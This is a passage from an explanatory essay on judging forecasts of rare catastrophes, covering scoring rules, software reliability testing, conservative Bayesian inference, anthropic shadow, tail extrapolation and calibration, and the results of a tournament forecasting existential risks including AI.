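However, most of this variation arises because F and G forecast different events, so one of them may simply get easier questions. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical wherever they agree, and that luck cancels out. The mathematician MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives the formulas for comparing two forecasters in this way. When the true probability is p, F reports p and G reports q, the difference between their Brier scores has an expected value of (q − p)² and a variance of 4p(1 − p)(q − p)². Averaged over all events, these come to about ε³/3 and ε⁴/3. For F to have a 95% chance of winning, the expected gap must be 1.645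 standard deviations, so

N ≈ 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² = 8.1/ε²

With a floor of 1%, that is about 81,000 forecasts.

| Comparison of F and G | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, order of magnitude | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events, with constants | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same events, normal approximation | 110,000 | 81,000 |

The last row is rough, because the comparison depends on about a thousand events with probabilities below 1%, of which only about five will happen. A thousand forecasts is still a lot for a tournament. MacKay won his department's 2010 football World Cup competition, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002 on the Brier score. By his own rule of thumb, he needed a margin of about 0.02 to show that he was the best forecaster, so he concludes that he probably got lucky.

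A more direct check, which does not need F, is to count how many of the events to which G gave 1% happened. Their true probabilities are spread between 0 and 1%, so about 0.5% of them should happen. In 3,200 such forecasts, a calibrated forecaster would expect 32 events and G would get about 16, which is enough to tell the two apart with roughly a 5% chance of error either way. If the true probabilities are nearer 1 in 1,000,000, the exaggeration is easier to detect. By the rule of three, 300 forecasts of 1% with no events are then enough.

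Systematic overestimates of tail risks are detectable wherever there are hundreds or thousands of similar cases, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling them "empirically undetectable".

Underestimates are harder to rule out than overestimates. Detecting a large error takes about 3/p cases, where p is the larger of the stated and true probabilities. For an overestimate, p is the stated probability, so a forecast of 1% can be checked with about 300 cases, however small the true probability is. For an underestimate, p is the true probability, which nobody knows in advance. If a forecaster says 1 in 1,000,000 and the true probability is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event. Showing that the true probability is no higher than the forecast would take about three million cases without an event.

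Under the log score, a forecaster who gave an event a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to choose the higher end of their range. But the penalty comes only after the event, and for a catastrophe with no similar cases, no one can check for an overestimate or an underestimate by counting outcomes.

A scoring rule designed for rare events still requires data. MacKay describes one for earthquakes, in which a forecaster who gives probability q receives 1 − q whatever happens, plus ln q (a negative number) if there is an earthquake. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the fixed payment by about a tenth, but cuts the penalty for an earthquake from 13.8 to 2.3. Apart from the constant 1, this rule is almost the same as the ordinary log score when q is small, since ln(1 − q) is close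 to −q. It would therefore take about as many forecasts as the log score to separate F from G.

Weather services have a related problem with yes-or-no warnings. Ferro (2007), in *Verification for deterministic forecasts of rare, binary events*, points out that most measures of their quality shrink to trivial values as the event becomes rarer. One is the hit rate, the proportion of events that had a warning. Ferro models it as κp^(1/η − 1), where p is the base rate and κ and η describe the quality of the forecasts. If κ is 1 and η is 0.8, the hit rate is 32% for events with a base rate of 1 in 100, but only 10% for those with a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Ferro estimates κ and η from moderately rare events, which provide more data, and assumes that the same pattern holds for rarer ones.

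### Software that should almost never fail

Engineers faced the same problem when aircraft began to depend on software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, which raises the total risk.

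In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. The average wait for a single failure is 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They added that cost rarely allows more than ten copies, and that a sound estimate needs more than one failure.

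Faster testing helps only with some systems. If a program handles one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, the wait drops to 1.3 years. But a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that speed saves no time.

Another approach is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the common faults first and leave the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

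They also calculate what a person should believe after a clean test. Suppose an assessor starts with no view about a program's failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the program will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run without failure therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without one. For plants, after 10,000 years without a catastrophe, this formula gives a credence of about 1 in 10,000 that one will happen next year. Being 95% confident that the annual rate is below 1 in 10,000 still takes 30,000 years without a catastrophe, as in the rule of three. A rule that limits the assessor's credence needs only a third as much data as one that requires 95% confidence that the rate is below the same limit.

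Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that treating all failure rates as equally likely is a strange way to represent ignorance. A common alternative normally lets the data dominate, but it gives no usable answer when there have been no failures. They therefore ask what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to end up confident. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to conclude that a program has an even chance of surviving a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor must already have given the program a 46% chance of surviving a million hours before the test.

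A good development method might justify such a belief, but its record is usually short too. If a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and the assessor began with no view about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next project fails is 1 in 12.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier work and found its basic message still valid. They wrote that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence, and that they had not set a universal limit, such as 1 in 10,000, as was commonly thought. Cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but doubts about whether the test equipment works properly matter more in such tests.

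### Starting from a claim that may be wrong

British regulators had to make such a judgment about the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the early 1990s. The original requirement was that the software in its main protection system should fail no more than 1 in 10,000 of the times it had to act. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted the weaker requirement.

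In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) ask when an assessor who is fairly confident of a strong claim is justified in treating a weaker one as certain. They noticed this reasoning in the Sizewell discussions. Their method has become known as conservative Bayesian inference.

The assessor states only a confidence of 1 − x that the probability of failure is at most y. Many distributions of belief fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the worst result. Before any operation, the worst case is that the probability of failure is exactly y if the bound holds and 1 if it does not. The assessor's credence in a failure is then x + y − xy. For someone who is 99% sure of a bound of 1 in 100,000, this is about 1 in 100, almost all of it from the chance that the bound is wrong.

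A clean record quickly improves this result, because a system that always fails would already have failed. After n trials without a failure, the worst-case credence is the highest value, over all possible z, of

[y(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + z(1 − z)ⁿx] / [(1 − y)ⁿ(1 − x) + (1 − z)ⁿx]

Here z is the probability of failure if the claim is false. A very high z would make the clean record unlikely, and a low z is not very dangerous, so the worst value is in between, at around 1/n when n is small. The table applies the formula to a plant whose operator claims that the yearly probability of catastrophe is at most 1 in 100,000, where the limit is 1 in 10,000.

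| Confidence in the claim | Worst-case credence at the start | Clean years until it is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 | about 3,100 |
| 80% | 1 in 5 | about 940 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 | about 440 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 41 |

These are far fewer than the 10,000 years that an assessor with no initial view would need. The assessor is already confident in the claim, so the years without a catastrophe only have to make the most dangerous alternatives implausible. The assessor in the first section, whose 1% doubt put their credence just above the limit, would need only eleven such years to bring it just below.

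The worst-case credence never drops below y, however long the record, unless the assessor also gives some probability to the system being free of faults and so unable to fail. Bishop and colleagues think that, for a very simple design, experts may find this probability easier to judge than a tiny probability of failure.

The method therefore relies on the assessor's confidence in the claim. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the example of an assessor who is 99% sure that an aircraft's probability of catastrophic failure per flight is at most 1 in a billion, and certain that it is at most 1 in 1,000. The assessor's worst-case credence in such a failure is about 1 in 100,000 per flight, ten thousand times the claimed figure. If the claim were strengthened to 1 in a trillion but the assessor's confidence in it stayed at 99%, the worst-case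 credence would barely change.

A modest record of past claims is enough to check a 99% confidence in a safety claim, though not the tiny probability being claimed. If assessors are calibrated, about 1 in 100 of the claims they hold with that confidence should be false. Bishop and colleagues recommend that companies and regulators study how often such claims have been wrong, and how badly. They give the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of serious errors. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes the expensive analyses behind such claims as "so often wrong". But a false claim may go unnoticed for a long time if the true probability is only somewhat above the claimed one.

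An assessor with no strong claim to start from needs many more trials if they reason cautiously. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, ask how many trials without a failure it takes to be about 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 tasks. An assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely needs 4,602. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities this assessor gives to three broad ranges of failure probability and assume the worst within each range, which raises the number to between 39,000 and 47,000. They also cite work showing that small departures from independence between trials can change such results significantly.

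A company can gather evidence by starting on a small scale. In the United States, human drivers are involved in about one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars are at least as safe, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, roughly what the rule of three implies. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, report that 69 million would be enough for someone already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. They propose enlarging a fleet step by step, so that the miles already driven safely justify each extension. This limits the harm if a car is less safe than its makers thought. It offers less protection when the first failure could be the catastrophe, as with the escape of a lethal virus from a laboratory.

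### Disasters that leave no one to record them

The record of past catastrophes is harder to interpret if a disaster would have killed everyone who might have recorded it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call the resulting bias an "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name.

Imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth, each with a 10% chance of a giant asteroid impact in some period. Suppose that an impact prevents intelligent life from existing afterwards on 90% of the planets it hits. Of the 100 planets hit, 10 still have observers at the end, as do the 900 that escaped. Only 10 of the 910 planets with observers, or 1.1%, have an impact in their past, so observers who treat this frequency as the risk underestimate it about ninefold. In general, if a disaster has probability P and observers exist afterwards with probability Q, the frequency in the surviving records is

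PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This frequency approaches zero as Q does, whatever the value of P. The bias is strongest for the recent past, because life has had time to recover from older disasters. Evidence that does not depend on anyone's survival on Earth, such as craters on the Moon, can help correct the bias.

If a catastrophe would leave no survivors, anyone who checks the record will find that it has never happened. One might conclude that a year without one is no evidence about the risk, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1 instead of 1.01. The difference is trivial for one year but becomes enormous over a long history.

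Critics reply that survival is still evidence, because it is more probable when the risk is low. The philosopher John Leslie had earlier made a similar point with the story of a prisoner whom every member of a firing squad misses. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023) argues that the shadow disappears even for people who reason as if they had been chosen at random from all observers, an approach that might seem to support the shadow. The disagreement is partly about whether and how one's own existence counts as evidence.

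In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall infer from humans' survival for about 200,000 years that the yearly probability of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000. This is the same calculation as the rule of three, with 10% in place of 5%. They considered whether survivorship bias could undermine the bound and judged it unlikely.

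An upper bound on yearly risk based on how long humanity has survived covers only dangers that people have faced throughout that time, such as asteroids and volcanoes. If a technology has existed for ten years without causing a catastrophe, that record rules out, at 95% confidence, only yearly probabilities above about 26%.

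## Extrapolating from smaller disasters to larger ones

A record with no catastrophes may still contain many smaller disasters. If their sizes follow a regular pattern, statisticians can extend the pattern to sizes nobody has seen.

### From ten deaths to ten thousand

The standard technique is called peaks over threshold. The analyst picks a threshold t that is high, but not so high that few past events exceed it, and splits the probability of a much larger event into two factors:

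P(Y > t + x) = P(Y > t) × P(Y > t + x | Y > t)

Counting past events gives the first factor, the frequency of passing the threshold. The second describes the excess, the amount by which events overshoot it. A theorem from 1974 makes the excess tractable. As Allen, Koh and colleagues explain in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2025), for most standard distributions the excess over a high enough threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

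P(Y > t + x | Y > t) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible event. If ξ is zero, the probability falls exponentially with size. If ξ is positive, it falls as a power law, which is much slower.

Suppose an industry has had 100 accidents with at least 10 deaths in the past 100 years, and their death tolls follow a power law with exponent α = 1/ξ. The probability that such an accident kills at least x people is then (x/10)^(−α). Since these accidents happen about once a year, the yearly probability of one with at least 10,000 deaths, 1,000 times the threshold, is about 1000^(−α).

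| Exponent α | Yearly probability of at least 10,000 deaths |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 in 250 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 500 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1.2 | 1 in 4,000 |

Each change of 0.1 in the exponent α doubles or halves the estimated probability. The usual estimate of α has a standard error of about α/√n, where n is the number of accidents. With 100 accidents and an estimate of 1, the 95% range for α is about 0.8 to 1.2, which covers the whole table. With 25 accidents in 25 years, the range widens to 0.6 to 1.4, and the yearly probability could be anywhere from 1 in 63 to 1 in 16,000.

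This still improves on counting only the largest accidents. If none of the 100 accidents killed 10,000 people, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% a year, about seven times higher than the top of the table. The improvement depends on assuming that the power law continues up to 10,000 deaths. With α = 1, the worst of 100 accidents would typically kill between one and two thousand people, so the record can't show whether the power law holds beyond that. The 1974 theorem doesn't settle this either, because it describes what happens as the threshold rises and doesn't specify how high the threshold must be.

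### Asteroids, wars and epidemics

Physics gives a reason to expect the pattern to hold for asteroids. Collisions break large bodies into pieces of many sizes, and the same laws of motion bring large and small pieces to Earth. An asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013. One ten times as wide, moving at the same speed, would have about 1,000 times the energy. Astronomers can also check the extrapolation against near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, most of which they have already found.

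However, this supports extrapolating the energy of impacts, not the number of deaths. The Chelyabinsk explosion injured more than a thousand people and killed nobody. A very large impact could cause famine worldwide by filling the atmosphere with dust, which small impacts don't do. Estimating deaths therefore requires a separate model of the harm.

Large wars and epidemics can have different mechanisms from small ones. If each infected person infects fewer than one other on average, outbreaks die out and very large ones are exponentially unlikely. If each infects more than one, an outbreak can grow until it runs short of people to infect. A long record of the smaller outbreaks is therefore little help in estimating the risk from a disease that spreads more easily. Similarly, a nuclear war differs from a border war in more than the number of soldiers, and a reactor meltdown differs from a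 leak in more than size, since several safeguards have to fail together.

People make such extrapolations anyway. Taleb and Pasquale Cirillo apply peaks over threshold to deaths in violent conflict in a chapter of Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). They also have to deal with unreliable death counts, conflicts missing from the record and the question of what counts as a single event.

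By a rough count, eleven wars, famines and epidemics since 1500 have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which puts the yearly probability of such an event at about 2%. With α = 1, an event that kills at least 10% would have a yearly probability of about 1 in 500. But α is very uncertain when estimated from only eleven events, so the 95% range for that probability runs from about 1 in 130 to 1 in 1,900.

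Extending the same line to a disaster that kills everyone gives a probability of about 1 in 5,000 a year, about 17 times the upper bound on natural extinction risk implied by humanity's long survival. The comparison is loose because the dangers have changed over that time, but it suggests that the line bends downward somewhere beyond the largest recorded disasters. It could also bend upward if a new technology makes the largest disasters easier to cause.

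### Judging forecasters after a disaster

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* why it is a mistake to test forecasts of extreme events by how they did when an extreme event happened. They point to the earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and the scientists were not cleared until 2015. Economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 gained a reputation for superior foresight.

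If forecasts are scored only in years when a disaster happens, the best strategy is to predict a disaster every year. Under the Brier score, someone who gives a disaster a 100% probability every year gets a perfect score of 0 in those years, while someone who correctly says 1 in 10,000 gets almost the worst possible score. Scoring the years without a disaster as well would show that the first forecaster was overconfident.

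The same thing happens with forecasts of size. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a signal and random noise. The signal accounted for a third of the variance. The "perfect" forecaster knows the signal and the spread of the noise. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the overall distribution of outcomes. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. The table gives their average log scores, where lower is better. For sizes, the log score uses the forecast's probability density at the actual outcome.

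| Forecaster | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, highest 5% only | Weighted score, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist does far worse than the others overall but scores best on the highest 5% of outcomes. This advantage disappears when the signal is strong, because the perfect forecaster then predicts most of the extreme outcomes. It is largest when events are hard to predict, as catastrophes usually are.

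The last column shows one remedy, a proper score that emphasizes the tail. Above the threshold, it works like the log score. Below it, the score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to staying below, so it penalizes the extremist for every false alarm. Another remedy is to group cases by forecast, as an ordinary calibration table does, instead of by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) applies the point to a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the manager reviews only those days, even calibrated forecasts of demand will look too low.

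Giving the tail more weight doesn't add data, though. In further simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests based on weighted scores were generally no better than tests based on the ordinary log score at identifying the superior forecast.

### A wrong tail with a good score

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved a more basic limit. If some distribution has a heavier tail than the true one, then under any proper score, forecasts with the wrong kind of tail can have expected scores arbitrarily close to the best possible.

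The proof mixes the true distribution with a small amount of a heavier-tailed one. Suppose the excess over 10 deaths is really exponential, with an average of 100. The probability that an accident kills at least 10,000 people is then less than 1 in 10^43. A forecaster who gives 99.9% weight to this distribution and 0.1% to the power law with α = 1 puts the probability at about 1 in 1,000,000. Yet the mixed forecast gives every outcome at least 99.9% of its true density, so its expected log score is at most 0.001 worse. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, subject to some technical conditions, the penalty under every proper score shrinks to zero as the weight on the wrong distribution does. But however small that weight is, the heavier-tailed distribution still determines the forecast probabilities of the largest events.

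They also prove that no scoring function can reward people specifically for reporting the correct tail exponent or the largest possible size. Allen and colleagues add that using several proper scores together doesn't avoid the problem with tails. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still lists this problem among the limitations of score-based evaluation, along with the large samples that rare events require.

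The theorem concerns the tail's behaviour in the limit, so it is less damaging to a rule about one fixed size. A tester can still treat "at least 10,000 deaths" as a yes-or-no event and score the probability assigned to it, although such an event may take a very long time to occur.

### Tail calibration

A forecast can also be calibrated overall but wrong about extremes. Hannaoui's *A Primer on Tail Calibration* gives an invented example of 24 monthly forecasts of mortgage defaults around the 2008 crisis. One forecaster's ranges contain the outcome in 83% of months and another's in 80%, but the first forecaster misses the crisis months, when errors cost the most.

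Allen and colleagues therefore define calibration separately for the tail, using the same split as peaks over threshold. The first part is occurrence. Among n forecasts, let Fᵢ(t) be the probability that forecast i gives to an outcome no higher than t. The occurrence ratio is

(number of outcomes above t) / Σ [1 − Fᵢ(t)]

It should approach 1 as t rises. A higher ratio means that the forecasts gave too little probability to passing the threshold.

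The second part is severity. For each outcome yᵢ above the threshold, the tester calculates its position in the forecast's own distribution of outcomes above the threshold:

zᵢ = [Fᵢ(yᵢ) − Fᵢ(t)] / [1 − Fᵢ(t)]

Suppose a forecast gives a 1% chance of more than 10 mm of rain and a 0.2% chance of more than 20 mm. Let z be the share of days above 10 mm that should be less wet than the observed day under the forecast. If 20 mm falls, z is 0.8. Over many days above 10 mm, the values of z should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, the forecast tail is too light.

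A forecast is tail calibrated if it passes both tests as the threshold rises toward the largest possible outcome. Each test catches errors that the other misses. A forecaster who makes every tail probability ten times too small can still predict the right distribution of excesses. Another can be right on average about how often outcomes exceed the threshold, but badly underestimate by how much. As with ordinary calibration, someone who uses only the overall distribution of past outcomes can pass both tests without knowing anything about a particular day.

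Allen and colleagues tested 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe from 2017 and 2018. They compared several ways of turning a set of 51 weather simulations into probabilities. Two of these methods corrected the simulations' systematic errors, one using a logistic distribution, which has a light tail, and the other using a generalized extreme value distribution, which allows a heavier tail.

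Both corrected forecasts were far better calibrated overall than the raw simulations. The logistic version was about 1% more accurate than the extreme value version on a standard proper score, so someone choosing by score would have preferred it. But it was badly miscalibrated for heavy rain because its tail was too light. Only the extreme value version was calibrated both overall and in the tail, though it still failed some formal tests, such as the occurrence test at 15 mm (p = 0.04).

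The highest threshold in the study was 15 mm, which rain at these stations had exceeded on about one day in 200. That leaves roughly 400 cases, many presumably from the same storms. A threshold exceeded on one day in 10,000 would leave about eight. The study shows that standard checks can miss a faulty tail, but even its highest threshold was too low to count as a catastrophe.

### Training forecasts for the extremes

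If ordinary scores neglect the tail, one response is to train forecasting models to be calibrated there. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, using three-day forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They defined extreme wind as speeds above 12.5 metres per second, which made up about 2.5% of the training observations.

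They trained three kinds of model, a simple statistical one and two based on neural networks. None gave calibrated forecasts of extreme wind when trained on a standard proper score. They then retrained the models, either with an added penalty for tail miscalibration or with an added score that gives extra weight to high winds. The table shows the percentage change in calibration, where a positive number is an improvement.

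| Model | Penalty: tail | Penalty: overall | Weighted score: tail | Weighted score: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical model | +65 | −187 | +45 | −14 |
| Neural network with a fixed shape of distribution | +2 | −16 | +49 | +10 |
| Neural network that generates samples | +57 | −42 | +49 | +1 |

The simple model was well calibrated overall to begin with, so the figure of −187% reflects a small absolute loss. Its calibration in the tail improved by more than this in absolute terms, but the penalty also made its ordinary forecasts about 5% less accurate. The weighted score was a better tradeoff. It improved calibration in the tail by 45% to 49% in all three models with little loss of accuracy, although it made the simple model's overall calibration somewhat worse.

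Wessel and colleagues trained each neural network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training, to see how much depended on chance. The copies had nearly the same overall score and calibration, but their tail calibration varied widely. Some copies of the fixed-shape network were reasonably calibrated for extreme wind, and others were severely miscalibrated. A developer who checked only the usual measures could not have told which kind they had. Both methods reduced this variation, but they need extreme events to train on, and Wessel and colleagues had too little data to use higher thresholds.

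### Losses with no practical ceiling

Taleb objects that yes-or-no forecasts leave out most of what matters. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb 2019), he describes a trader who expects the market to rise but bets on a fall. The bet is consistent with the forecast if a rise is likely but small, and a fall is unlikely but could be enormous. He also cites Morgan Stanley, which in 2007 tried to protect itself against a "collapse" in property prices, but with a position that would gain from a mild decline and lose heavily from a severe one.

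Taleb compares the expected loss from events above a threshold K with a shortcut, K times the probability of passing K. For distributions with thin tails, such as the normal distribution, the ratio of the two approaches 1 as K rises. For a power law with α above 1, it approaches

α / (α − 1)

The ratio is 2 when α is 2, about 7 when α is 1.16, and 11 when α is 1.1. In the accident example, accidents with at least 10 deaths would average 20 deaths if α is 2 and 110 if α is 1.1. Two forecasters could agree on the probability of such an accident, and both be perfectly calibrated, while their estimates of expected deaths differ more than fivefold.

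Taleb concludes that for most businesses "being calibrated in probability is meaningless". That is too strong. The expected loss is the frequency of accidents times their average size, so a tenfold error in the frequency is also a tenfold error in the expected loss. Yes-or-no probabilities can even supply the average size, if there are enough of them:

Expected loss = ∫ P(loss > x) dx, over all x from 0 upward

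A forecaster who is calibrated at every threshold therefore gets the average loss right. Taleb acknowledges that an infinite series of yes-or-no bets could reproduce an open-ended loss, but he considers this useless in practice.

The accident example supports him on that point. If α is 1.1, half of all expected deaths come from accidents that kill more than 10,000 people, and only about 1 accident in 2,000 is that large. At one accident a year, nobody could check the probabilities that determine half of the expected deaths. If α is 2, accidents of that size account for only 0.1% of expected deaths, and checking the lower thresholds is nearly enough. How strong the objection is depends on α, which is hard to estimate.

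How much a single probability leaves out also depends on what the rule is meant to limit. Deaths can't exceed the world's population, though Taleb treats such a distant limit as if it didn't exist. Human extinction has only one size, so a single probability leaves nothing out, but it leaves out most of the information about a "catastrophe" that could kill a thousand people or a billion. Separate limits for different sizes would recover some of that information. The American nuclear regulator considered a similar approach, with a stricter figure for a large release of radioactive material than for a core melt.

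The dispute extends to forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give the best probabilities for future events. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) rejected Taleb's description of their tournament research as an attempt to assess tails. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Probability Conflation* that expert judgment fails to reflect tail risk and that tournaments are incompatible with methods such as extreme value theory. That overstates the conflict, since organizers could ask about several thresholds for the same kind of disaster. But the results could settle only the questions about sizes that occur often enough to be counted, and forecasts for larger sizes would still depend on the exponent.

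## Whether forecasting skill carries over to catastrophe estimates

When no one can check an estimate of a catastrophe, people often judge the forecaster instead. They reason that someone who was calibrated on resolved questions also deserves trust on an unresolved one. Superforecasters are the obvious people to ask because they have top records in forecasting tournaments on short-range questions.

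For this inference to work, the forecaster's skill has to carry over despite several changes. The subject shifts from elections and commodity prices to events without precedent, the horizon grows from months to decades, and the probabilities are much smaller. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that most evidence about forecasting comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. Forecasters also have little to lose by being careless, because nobody will score their answers for decades, if ever.

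Narayanan and Kapoor give an extreme example in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, the record would not make the claim more believable. But that claim is absurd to begin with, and the forecaster gives no reasons for it. A superforecaster who studies a risk for months and then puts it at 0.4% is harder to dismiss.

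### A tournament about extinction

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first made forecasts in private, then discussed and revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organizers combined the two groups in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

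The institute set money aside to reward accuracy on questions due by 2024 and 2030. It could not do this for extinction by 2100, so participants gave their own estimates without a reward for accuracy. They did have an incentive to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, but the institute's main results use the participants' own estimates. A post by Rose Hadshar and the institute gives the medians for AI.

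| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

"Extinction" here includes a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The medians do not show how much the members of each group disagreed. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

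Both groups had a long record to work from for natural causes of extinction, such as asteroids, and both put the chance of extinction from them by 2100 at about 0.004%. Experts gave higher figures only for risks without such a record.

Months of discussion did little to narrow this gap. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI began at 0.5% and the AI experts' at 6%, and the ratio between them fell only from 12 to 8. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side materially moved the other. They also found that people who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts over the long range but not the short range. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the risk of an embarrassing result is remote. If so, sound forecasting on short-range questions is a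 poor guide to forecasting on long-range ones. However, someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only after several decades would show the same pattern.

The debate may also have been too shallow to change minds. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise and thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) gives dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

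### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

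But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which suited both rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The tournament therefore confirmed that its participants forecast better than the public, but mostly on questions where extending the current trend would have done as well.

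The trend rule has no obvious counterpart for extinction, because there is no series to extend. The questions on AI are more relevant because the results surprised people. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
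| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results are far from independent, since all four reflect the rapid improvement of the same kind of AI system. If they amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of only between two and four. If they were independent, the factor would be about 65, the product of the four ratios.

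Experts also had larger errors than superforecasters on two questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate on climate technology but more accurate in the other field.

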